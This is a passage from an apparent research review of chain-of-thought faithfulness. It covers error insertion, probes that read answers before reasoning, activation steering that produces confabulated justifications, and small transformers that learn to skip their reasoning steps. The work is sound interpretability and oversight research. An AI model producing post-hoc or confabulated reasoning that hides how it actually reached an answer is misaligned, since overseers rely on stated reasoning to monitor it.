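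Silent repairs make many of the continuations hard to classify. If the altered step gives 7 apples and the model computes with the correct number, 3, without comment, it may have detected the error or never used that step. With its original prompt, the judge counted this as a correction, but two people who labeled 500 continuations by hand usually counted it as ignoring the error. The split between those two columns of the table is therefore unreliable.

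The share that followed the error does not depend on the prompt, because it is based on whether the final answer is wrong. The two human labelers always agreed on whether it was wrong, and their label matched the published one 96.2% of the time.

Most of the remaining disagreement came from BBH, where the software sometimes misread a correct answer as wrong. In a random sample of 25 BBH continuations, Gemma followed the error in 11 (44%) according to the published labels, but in only 6 (24%) according to the human labelers. On MMLU, the human labelers found that it followed the error in 4 of 27 (15%). The 40.9% figure for BBH is therefore probably too high, and these samples are too small to show that the true rate is higher than MMLU's. The comparison between MMLU subjects is more reliable, because the human labelers agreed with all the published MMLU labels on whether Gemma had followed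 an error.

### Harder tasks or different errors

GSM8K was both the easiest task and the only one with altered numbers, so its low rate could have come from either. Jia and Mu therefore inserted errors in words into GSM8K chains and errors in numbers into chains for a harder BBH task, multistep arithmetic. These are the shares of errors that Gemma followed:

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
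|---|---|---|
| In numbers or operators | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| In words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Jia and Mu compare the 6.5% with the 64.5%, but these figures differ in the type of error as well as the task. The fair comparisons are along the rows. On the harder task, the rate rises about 16-fold for numerical errors and roughly triples for errors in words. The 16-fold figure may overstate the effect of the task, because most of the numerical errors in GSM8K were changed operators, which Gemma seldom followed. For changed numbers alone, the rate is 8.6% on GSM8K and 64.5% on the harder task.

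Difficulty clearly matters, and so does the type of error. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed wrong numbers more than three times as often as wrong claims. On two other BBH tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, numerical errors had slightly less effect than errors in words, perhaps because the numerical errors were irrelevant.

Jia and Mu fitted a regression to all their data and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. These figures deserve caution because the top level of difficulty in the regression was multistep arithmetic, which contained only numerical errors. The regression therefore counted the extra effect of wrong numbers on that task as an effect of difficulty.

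### Llama and a distilled DeepSeek model

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy / followed | MMLU: accuracy / followed | BBH: accuracy / followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
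| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three tasks and followed more errors on each. It followed about 12% of numerical errors on GSM8K and about 78% on multistep arithmetic. When the altered step on GSM8K instead asserted a wrong answer in words, Llama ended its response there in 97.7% of cases.

The DeepSeek model followed far fewer errors, and the link with accuracy was weaker. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking learned in training. However, they placed the errors in the steps that the model writes after its long initial thinking, so another explanation is that the answer may already have been fixed by then and these steps mattered less. The DeepSeek results are also harder to interpret because they come from only 1,603 continuations and the model's accuracy on GSM8K was less than half its published figure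 of about 85%.

### Why GPT-3.5 collapsed on GSM8K and Gemma did not

Gemma followed 3.9% of errors on GSM8K, while corrupted chains cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same benchmark to almost zero. The experiments gave the models very different tasks, so these findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

| Study | What the experimenter alters | What follows the error | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
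| Bao and colleagues | Numbers throughout the chain | The rest of the corrupted chain | At once |
| Lanham and colleagues | One sentence | New steps from the model | In a new turn, after the new steps |
| *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | One step | Nothing | At once |
| Jia and Mu | One step | New steps from the model | At the end of those steps |

GPT-3.5 was given a chain full of wrong numbers, including one at the end that it could copy, and could not redo any of the working before it answered. Gemma was given a chain with only one wrong step and could write as much as it needed afterwards. In the apple problem, it could take the 3 from the question and write the correct sum.

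*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* helps separate the effect of the procedure from that of the model, because it also tests Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K. It measures the correct answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer. When Gemma had to answer immediately after a single wrong step, this lead shrank by 61.5% on average. (This does not mean that 61.5% of its answers became wrong, since the correct answer can still score highest with a smaller lead.) Some of the loss must come from the missing later steps. Even so, the same model on the same benchmark looks much more dependent on its chain when it has to answer immediately.

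The models probably differ too, since GPT-4 hardly suffered under the procedure that ruined GPT-3.5's accuracy.

The experiment shows that Gemma can replace almost any single step, but not that it can answer without a chain. After the error, Gemma writes several new steps, and its answer may depend on them entirely. Jia and Mu therefore go too far, for GSM8K, when they describe chains on easy tasks as "decorative". Testing whether Gemma needs a chain would require giving it the same questions and allowing it no steps.

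### Following an error or failing to notice it

A model that follows an inserted error on a hard task may do so because it cannot detect the error. It might rely on its chain just as much on easy tasks, where it can detect and correct such errors.

Let *u* be the share of cases in which the model uses the altered step, and *r* the share of those in which it repairs the error before answering. The rate of following errors is then

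*u* × (1 − *r*)

If Gemma uses the altered step every time (*u* = 1 on every task) but repairs 96.1% of numerical errors on GSM8K and 35.5% on multistep arithmetic, it will follow the remaining 3.9% and 64.5%, exactly the rates Jia and Mu found. Their results are therefore compatible with constant reliance on the chain and a varying ability to repair it. We cannot use the labels for ignored and corrected errors to determine whether reliance also varies, because a silent repair can receive either label.

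The objection is strongest for the hardest MMLU subjects. Gemma got 36% of college mathematics questions right, and blind guessing among four options would give 25%. If Gemma could reliably answer some questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it answered about 15% reliably and guessed another 21% correctly. By that estimate, about 59% of its right answers were lucky guesses, compared with 2.5% in high-school psychology. Jia and Mu inserted errors only into chains that had led to right answers, but in a subject like college mathematics many of those answers were lucky guesses. It is not surprising that such answers changed when the chain asserted something else.

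Multistep arithmetic is better evidence that a model relies on its chain. The answers are whole numbers, which a model can seldom guess, and Gemma had computed each step correctly before the experimenters altered it. Gemma also followed wrong numbers far more often than wrong claims in words, as we would expect if it used the numbers in its chain to compute the next ones. It may still have been unable to check a number already in its chain, which is a different task from computing it.

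Jia and Mu also varied the size of the errors. Gemma followed 68.1% of the errors that added 1 to a number and 66.4% of those that doubled it. Jia and Mu argue that these similar rates rule out the alternative explanation that any sufficiently disruptive change would have derailed the model on a hard task. The rates do not show that Gemma could have noticed the errors, since a model that never rechecks a number will miss large errors as well as small ones.

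A useful control would be to reword the same step without changing its meaning and count how often the model still answers incorrectly. On difficult questions, any change to the chain might change a fragile answer. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test suggests that this effect is small on average, but they used a different model and measured overall accuracy, not how often individual answers changed.

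None of this matters much when the wrong step comes from outside, such as from a faulty tool, a retrieved document or another AI system. The model gives a wrong answer whether it trusted the step or failed to notice the error. Jia and Mu mention these cases as practical uses of their method, and their results apply more directly here than to a model's own errors.

### Where in the chain errors matter most

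Gemma followed 33.5% of the errors inserted a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of those three quarters through. An early error leaves more steps to build on it. Gemma followed 19.7% of errors when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when nine or more remained. Task difficulty complicates the comparison, because the hardest tasks often had short chains.

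*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the greatest influence comes later, usually 70–85% of the way through the chain. It calls this point the "reasoning horizon" and defines it as the step, excluding the first, where an error most reduces the correct answer's lead. According to the paper, the steps after it have little effect or even a harmful one.

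The two results need not conflict. In Jia and Mu's experiment, the model keeps writing after an early error, so the error can affect every later step. When the model has to answer immediately, there are no later steps to affect, and the result depends on how much the last visible step influences the answer. Lanham and colleagues also asked for immediate answers when they cut chains short, and on AQuA the model seldom reached its eventual answer before the last two steps.

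The evidence for the horizon is weaker than the paper suggests. Some step must always have the largest effect, so finding a peak does not prove that influence fades after it. In the paper's table, the peak falls anywhere from step 5 of 8 to the last step. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, Llama and a DeepSeek coding model both peaked at step 16 of 16, so there were no later steps where influence could fade. An error in a late step may also have little effect because the correct steps before it were already enough to determine the answer. With 100 examples per task, the results give little support for the paper's suggestion that one could delete the last 15–30% of a chain.

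On those puzzles, errors in Gemma's chain unexpectedly increased the correct answer's lead, by 52.5% on average, and the effect was larger after step 11. Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right, so it seems to have had another way of reaching the answer, which the chain interfered with.

### Influence and uncertainty

A step can also influence an answer that doesn't logically depend on it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, had a language model identify which steps of a chain support the answer. They then compared the probabilities the tested model gave to possible answers with the whole chain and with only the supporting steps. The difference shows how much the other steps influence the answer.

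For Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model, this accounted for about 3% of the answer's total dependence on the chain in two sets of mathematics problems and 5% in questions that require several facts. The rest came from steps that did support the answer.

The share of unsupported influence was larger when the model was less certain. Liu and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Across five models and three datasets, the rank correlation between entropy and this share ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, where 1 means the two always rise together. The pattern was specific to the answer and weakened for steps further back in the chain.

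This fits with Gemma's greater tendency to follow errors on harder tasks, since a model that is less certain of its answer should be easier to sway. But Liu and colleagues found only a correlation, which may arise because extra steps can change little once the supporting steps have made a model certain. They also found no consistent relationship between unsupported influence and whether the answer was right. A model can be certain of a wrong answer, so its accuracy on a task and its certainty about a particular answer may give different predictions of how far a stray step will sway it.

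## Answers that can be read inside the model before it reasons

The experiments so far change text and record the effect on the answer. Several suggest that a model can reach an answer without its chain of thought, but this evidence comes only from the model's behavior. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can check whether that activity predicts the answer before the model writes its first step.

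### How a linear probe works

For every token, each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, whether the model will eventually answer yes or no. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't easily solve the question itself.

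Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, made such a probe from two averages. Their prompts end with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the colon, the last token before the chain. They then let the model reason and answer. Over 500 training questions, they averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for those it answered no, and subtracted:

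w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between w and the question's activations x, so the score is higher when x points more closely in the direction of w.

Suppose each token had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) before a yes and (1, 2) before a no. Then w, the difference between these averages, is (2, −1). A question with activations (2.5, 1.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.54 with w, and one with (1, 3) has −0.14, so the first is more likely to get a yes.

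The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, also written AUROC. Here it is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model answers yes than to a random question it answers no. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

### Yes-or-no answers at the colon

Cox and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to spot anachronisms, check conclusions about the order of three objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable and decide whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

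For each model and task, the researchers also took 50 correct responses and replaced the chain of thought, once with an ellipsis and once with a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
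| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where some models also gained most from reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, rose from 65.4% without a chain of thought to 89.6% with one. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer during the chain on this task, but usually have it before the chain starts on the others.

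Individual results fit this less neatly. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUC of only 0.690, yet the ellipsis changed none of the model's 50 answers. The model didn't need its chain for those questions, so it may have computed the answers in the few tokens after the ellipsis, or encoded them in a way that this probe misses. On sports, the probe for Gemma 2 9B reached 0.956, but the ellipsis changed 52% of the answers. So answers can depend on the chain even when the probe's AUC is high.

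Although the answers to the anachronism questions could be predicted almost perfectly before the model reasoned, a misleading chain of thought overturned more than half of them in every model. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model holds its early answer "defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can overturn it.

### Steering the answer

A probe shows only a correlation. To test for a cause, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes:

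x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model's answer toward yes, and a negative α pushes it toward no. On one sports question, Cox and colleagues' model normally produced a true premise and the correct answer. With α = 8, its chain of thought included the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and it gave the opposite answer.

Any large disturbance might change answers, so the researchers also steered with random vectors of the same length as w and at right angles to it. Steering along w flipped more answers than this baseline for every model and task, most clearly in the larger models. The flip rate for the random vectors tended to level off around 50%, as it would if the model were guessing.

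GPT-5-mini then classified the chains of thought for the flipped answers. Cox and colleagues call a chain a confabulation if it invents a false premise that supports the new answer, a non-entailment if its premises are true but the answer does not follow, and a hallucination if it has both faults. In a random sample of 200 flips, GPT-5-mini initially labelled 47 chains as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and 108 as hallucinations. The confabulations are good evidence that a steered model can still produce a coherent argument. But over half the sample was incoherent, so steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

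### Decisions to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning-trained models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Its accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the chain and was nearly perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed in over 80% of cases.

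For steering, the researchers took 100 new examples for each condition. They either suppressed a tool call that the model would have made or injected one that it would not have made. They give the overall range of flips as 7–79%. At the strongest setting, with the models reasoning first, the rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Suppressed calls | Injected calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
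| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions at all, so the effect was specific to this direction.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play songs. When steered toward a tool call, it writes that the user may want the song, that the available tool controls the volume, and that the correct action is therefore to set the volume to 100.

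Two language models classified how the chains changed. On When2Call, they agreed on a category for 58 of the injected calls that Qwen3-4B made. In 53 of these, the chain contained invented facts, default values or user intentions, and in the other 5 it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. Of 27 flips under suppression on the same benchmark, 18 came with much longer hesitation and only 7 with a fluent argument for the new choice. Steered chains thus often justify the new decision, but mainly when steering produces a call that the request doesn't support.

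Steering also worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned first. On When2Call, injection flipped 62% of decisions with a chain and 29% without one. If the decision were final before the chain began, the chain should make little difference to steering. The gap suggests that steering changes decisions partly through the chain, although Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the response, so a chain also gave steering hundreds more tokens to act on.

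### Forced early answers

Researchers can also track a model's answer as the chain unfolds. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three predictions of the final answer at successive points in chains from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The first came from a probe. The second was a forced answer, obtained by cutting the chain short and making the model choose an option immediately, as Lanham and colleagues had done. The third came from a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial chain and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached.

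Ordinary linear probes performed near chance inside these long chains because no single token reliably carries the answer. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarize this with the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

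They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in text after becoming confident of its answer. The measure does not fully support that term. The monitor could decline to answer, but the probe always had to pick one of four options, so the early gap between them partly reflects the difference between a best guess and an answer stated in the text. The gap confirms that many MMLU questions are easy enough for a strong model to answer at once, but it does not show that the later reasoning could not have changed the answer. The measure also ignores any constant lead of one over the other, because it compares only their rates of improvement.

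One of the paper's examples shows such a change. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a print statement without parentheses does in Python 3, it at first leaned toward the output that Python 2 would give, and the probe's confidence in that wrong option rose to 90%. At step 38 of its chain of thought, the model turned to the difference between the two versions. The probe's prediction switched at about the same time, so its earlier confidence did not mean that the answer was settled.

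Signs of doubt in the text were also somewhat informative. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these chains and 4.5% in the others.

### When the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence. Let pᵢ be the model's confidence in its top answer after sentence i. The gain from that sentence is

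Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, this gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to settle in a single step. The boundary came 13–23% of the way through the chain in Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. Scalena and colleagues therefore think that the model family matters more than difficulty, contrary to the emphasis in *Reasoning Theater*.

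The study excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so the results describe cases where reasoning helped. In a test on competition mathematics, numbers were changed either before or after the boundary, and gpt-oss-20b was then asked for an answer. When 20% of the numbers were changed, the model still gave the original answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after. When 50% were changed, it did so in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

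The steps before the boundary clearly matter more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the chain with early errors stopped at the boundary, while the one with late errors still contained all the correct early steps. Heavy corruption of the later steps still changed 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling those steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. The later steps may be unnecessary, but errors in them can still change the answer.

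A stricter definition of commitment can place it later in the chain. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later cut. By this standard, the models it tested usually committed near the end of the chain, although a probe could find information about carried digits much earlier.

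### A decision that becomes readable late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought or further training, the model chose to speak almost every time, which made it useless for this task.

Before the model began its chain of thought, a probe on its activations predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain, then jumped to 0.976 at the end.

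Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, and it gave the opposite result. A probe on its activations at the end of the prompt reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the words alone. The method can therefore detect an early decision on this task when there is one.

The result comes from only 196 examples and four positions in the chain, and the probe at the end may just be detecting a decision that the model has already written down. The main test used three-line excerpts; on full conversations, the activations before the chain did carry a modest signal beyond the text. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that reasoning-trained models generally decide first and reason afterwards.

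### What a probe may be picking up

*Why2Speak* and *Therefore I am. I Think* both study a choice between acting and not acting, but their results differ on when the choice becomes readable. The tasks may explain the difference, since a missing tool is easier to notice than a good moment to interrupt. The papers also use different controls. Mendi and Bent found that mixing examples from different sources made early decisions look more readable than they were, because a probe could learn to recognize the source.

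The tool benchmarks are exposed to this problem. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and the BFCL test combines one collection of questions that the tools can solve with another that they can't. A probe could score well by detecting whether a suitable tool is available, without detecting any decision by the model. Tool availability is a property of the question that the model has to represent in order to decide.

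This explanation works less well for the anachronism results. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered correctly only 67.2% of the time on that task after its chain of thought, while the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that merely detected real anachronisms would have done much worse, unless many of the failures were responses that the software couldn't read. The activations must have contained information about how this model would respond. That information could still reflect a leaning that the chain usually doesn't change. Cox and colleagues also suggest that the direction represents a general concept such as "implausible", not a specific answer.

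A probe used partway through the chain of thought may also pick up the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, 2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed it just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe for the candidate the model was about to name was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it.

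Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where the final answer was much more readable than the next mention. This supports Boppana and colleagues' finding of early answers on that benchmark. But the model, the task and the type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't tell which change caused the reversal.

Even a real signal may not affect what the model does. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe at the first reasoning step can predict errors with an AUC of 0.79, before any error appears in the text. Four attempts to use this signal to correct the model failed. Cox and colleagues could read gpt-oss-20b's answers to anachronism questions before its chain of thought with an AUC above 0.9, but steering the model had a negligible effect compared with random pushes.

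### Interventions that change the mechanism

Steering and corrupted chains both put a model into a state that it wouldn't normally enter. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that this can change the mechanism researchers want to measure. They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the chain first reaches 511 and then continues with 511 + 30 = 541. The researchers changed the 511 in the second sum to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641.

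The model followed the altered number in only 21.1% of cases, which would normally suggest that the step had little influence. But the model might have relied on the step until it detected an error. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded how much attention each token gave to earlier tokens in ordinary runs on other sums. When they forced the model to use that attention pattern on the altered chain, it followed the altered number in 73.3% of cases. As a control, they imposed patterns from runs that also contained an altered digit, and the rate was 14.7%, so imposing a fixed pattern was not enough by itself to produce the increase.

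The experiment helps estimate how often the model uses a step (*u*) and how often it then repairs the error (*r*), which the previous section could not separate in the rate of following errors, *u* × (1 − *r*). If the ordinary attention pattern prevents all repairs, *u* is 0.733. The observed error-following rate of 0.211 then implies that *r* is about 0.71. On this estimate, the model uses the step in nearly three quarters of cases and usually recovers when someone puts an error in it.

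The estimate covers one step of one easy task, and the effect was weaker at most other steps. Imposing a borrowed attention pattern is also artificial, so the 73.3% figure does not directly measure normal behavior. Still, the control is strong evidence that a test with altered text can underestimate how much a model normally relies on its chain.

Steering can err in the other direction. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing an internal representation that normally has little effect activated a dormant pathway to the output. This is a real concern here because the changes were large. Adding w once would turn the average activations before a no into the average before a yes, but Cox and colleagues added up to 20 times w, and Esakkiraja and colleagues up to 30 times.

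Cox and colleagues steered every token after the colon, including the answer tokens, but left the activations at the colon unchanged. Their experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence an answer, but not that its value before the chain normally does. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from steering the answer tokens directly. This could also explain the non-entailments, which they otherwise take as evidence that the direction can affect the answer without acting through the chain.

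The confabulations are ambiguous too. If the direction represents "plausible", steering may lead the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and that false premise may then produce the wrong answer. The chain would then be part of the cause rather than a justification after the fact.

A more direct test would change the activations only at the colon, by about the usual difference between a yes and a no, and then let the model write its chain and answer. If the answer flipped, the researchers could replace the new chain with the original while keeping the change at the colon. An answer that stayed flipped would suggest that the early state affects it directly, while a return to the original answer would suggest that the effect runs through the chain.

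## A small transformer that learns to skip its own reasoning

The experimenters in the previous sections used models that others had already trained, so they could measure how weakly an answer depended on its chain of thought, but not how that weak dependence had formed. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial arithmetic, where they knew the correct rule and controlled every error in the data. The autoregressive training in the title is ordinary next-token training.

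### One training sequence

A sequence consists of a problem, one reasoning step and a solution:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 97, and 18 − 19 = −1 becomes 96. Each number from 0 to 96 is a single token, and the whole sequence has 11 tokens. The standard model had three layers and learned from 2 million such sequences to predict everything after the problem. In the earlier notation, the problem is the instruction Z, the step is the chain X and the solution is the answer Y.

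After writing the step, the model has two ways to reach the solution. It can evaluate 18 − 19, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, or it can go back to the problem and work out 2 × 9 − 19 directly, which they call skip-step reasoning. Both give 96. The two routes agree on every correct chain, so a perfect score on correct chains is compatible with either. They separate only when an experimenter inserts a step that doesn't fit the problem:

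| Text before the solution | Solution from the step | Solution from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → | 96 | 96 |
| 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → | 21 | 96 |

A purely stepwise model fits Bao and colleagues' type I (chain only), and a purely skip-step model fits type II (instruction only).

### Two definitions of faithfulness

Let f₁(Z) be the correct step for problem Z, and f₂(X) the correct value of step X. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness in two ways:

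- **By consistency:** for every problem Z, the model writes X = f₁(Z) and then Y = f₂(f₁(Z)).
- **By intervention:** for every problem Z, the model writes X = f₁(Z), and for every pairing of a problem with a step X, including mismatched ones, it answers Y = f₂(X).

The second definition implies the first. If the model always writes the correct step and always answers with the value of the step in its context, its answer must be f₂(f₁(Z)). The reverse doesn't hold, because a skip-step model can write the correct step, 18 − 19, but compute 96 directly from the problem. Such a model passes the consistency test on every problem but fails in the second row of the table. For any problem, the first number of the step could take 97 values, and the consistency test covers only the correct one.

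Real models rarely fit either definition fully, so Wang and colleagues measured rates. For intervention, they replaced the first number in the model's own step with a random one and counted how often its preferred solution stayed the same. This "non-flip rate" is near 0 for a stepwise model and near 1 for a skip-step model. For consistency, they measured the share of wrong steps that still led to the right solution.

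### Noise decides which route wins

Wang and colleagues corrupted some of the training sequences by replacing either a factor in the problem or the first number in the step with a random number. They left the solution unchanged. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96 could become 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96, where only the problem still predicts the solution, or 2 × 5 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where only the step does.

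If 1% of problems and 10% of steps are corrupt, evaluating the step predicts about 90% of solutions and skipping it predicts about 99%. The model ended up using whichever source was more reliable:

| Corrupted problems | Corrupted steps | Route at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | Mixed |
| 10% | 1% | Stepwise |

They also trained models at many other noise levels. For each level of noise in the problems, both measures of unfaithfulness stayed near zero until the noise in the steps passed a threshold, then rose steeply. The threshold was somewhat higher than the noise in the problems, so models kept using the step even when it was slightly less reliable than the problem.

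With no noise at all, both routes predict every solution, yet the model learned the stepwise one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simpler rules, since the step contains one operation and the problem two. Two further experiments support them. When they lengthened the problem to three operations, models tolerated more noise in the step before abandoning it. They also swapped the order of the first two parts:

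18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96

The model still took its solution from 18 − 19, although the longer expression was now right before the solution, where the reasoning had been. So the original model used its reasoning step because it was the easier expression to evaluate, not because of its position in the chain. The same bias led the second model to skip the middle of its sequence.

### From stepwise to skip-step during training

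With 1% of problems and 10% of steps corrupted, a single model went through several phases. Within the first 1,000 updates, it learned where the operators and arrows go. It then reasoned step by step, with about 90% accuracy. In the mixed phase that followed, it gave a confident solution when the problem and the step agreed, but spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they disagreed. Finally, it switched to skip-step reasoning, and its accuracy rose to about 99%.

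The training objective explains this order. Training penalizes a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. At these noise levels, the lowest average penalty for the solution is roughly 0.78 for stepwise reasoning, 0.50 for the mixed strategy and 0.10 for skip-step reasoning. The mixed strategy gets no more solutions right than stepwise reasoning, but it avoids confident mistakes, so accuracy stalled in this phase while the penalty kept falling.

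However, training does not always find the best strategy. When the problems and steps were equally noisy (10% each), the model was still in the mixed phase after 62,500 updates. After a disagreement, the best prediction would have given about 47% to each of the two candidate solutions, which is far from an even spread over 97 numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was stuck in a local minimum, where no small change would improve it.

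Runs that differed only in their random seed also went through the phases at different times and sometimes ended in different phases. A five-layer model switched to skip-step reasoning within 10,000 updates and showed no temporary rise in uncertainty, though the rise returned when Wang and colleagues made the task harder by using modulo 113. The general drift toward the more reliable source is therefore better established than the exact sequence of phases.

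### Signs of an internal check

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's last layer on consistent and inconsistent chains, measuring the differences in the largest activation at the solution and in the attention scores. Both differences grew sharply around the start of the mixed phase and later shrank. The researchers interpret this as "implicit self-verification", in which the network checks whether the problem and the step agree.

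The network's predictions depend on the disagreement, so some part of it must detect that disagreement. The last layer determines the prediction, so its activity has to differ if the model is confident in one case and maximally uncertain in the other. So the measurements confirm when the change happens but don't identify a mechanism that detects the disagreement. To find one, the researchers would have to disable a candidate feature and see whether the model became confident about inconsistent chains again.

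Their experiment on shortcuts has a more serious problem. They trained a model on problems of the form (a − b) × c, modulo 38, and treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut to the solution, comparable to a hint in a prompt. They conclude that the model skipped its reasoning more often on these problems. But when c = 0, the solution is 0 whatever the step's first number is, and when c = 19, replacing that number at random changes the solution only half the time. Even a model that always followed its reasoning would keep its solution in about half of these tests, so the experiment can't show whether the model used the shortcut or followed its reasoning.

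### Why training can leave the chain unused

The training penalty for a whole sequence splits into two parts:

−ln P(X | Z) − ln P(Y | X, Z)

The first part rewards the model for writing the kind of step that appears in the training data, and the second rewards it for predicting the solution from all the preceding text. Neither part requires the model to get the solution from the step, since next-token training rewards it for using whichever earlier text best predicts the solution. A model can therefore learn to write a chain because chains are common in its data, and separately learn to answer directly from the question.

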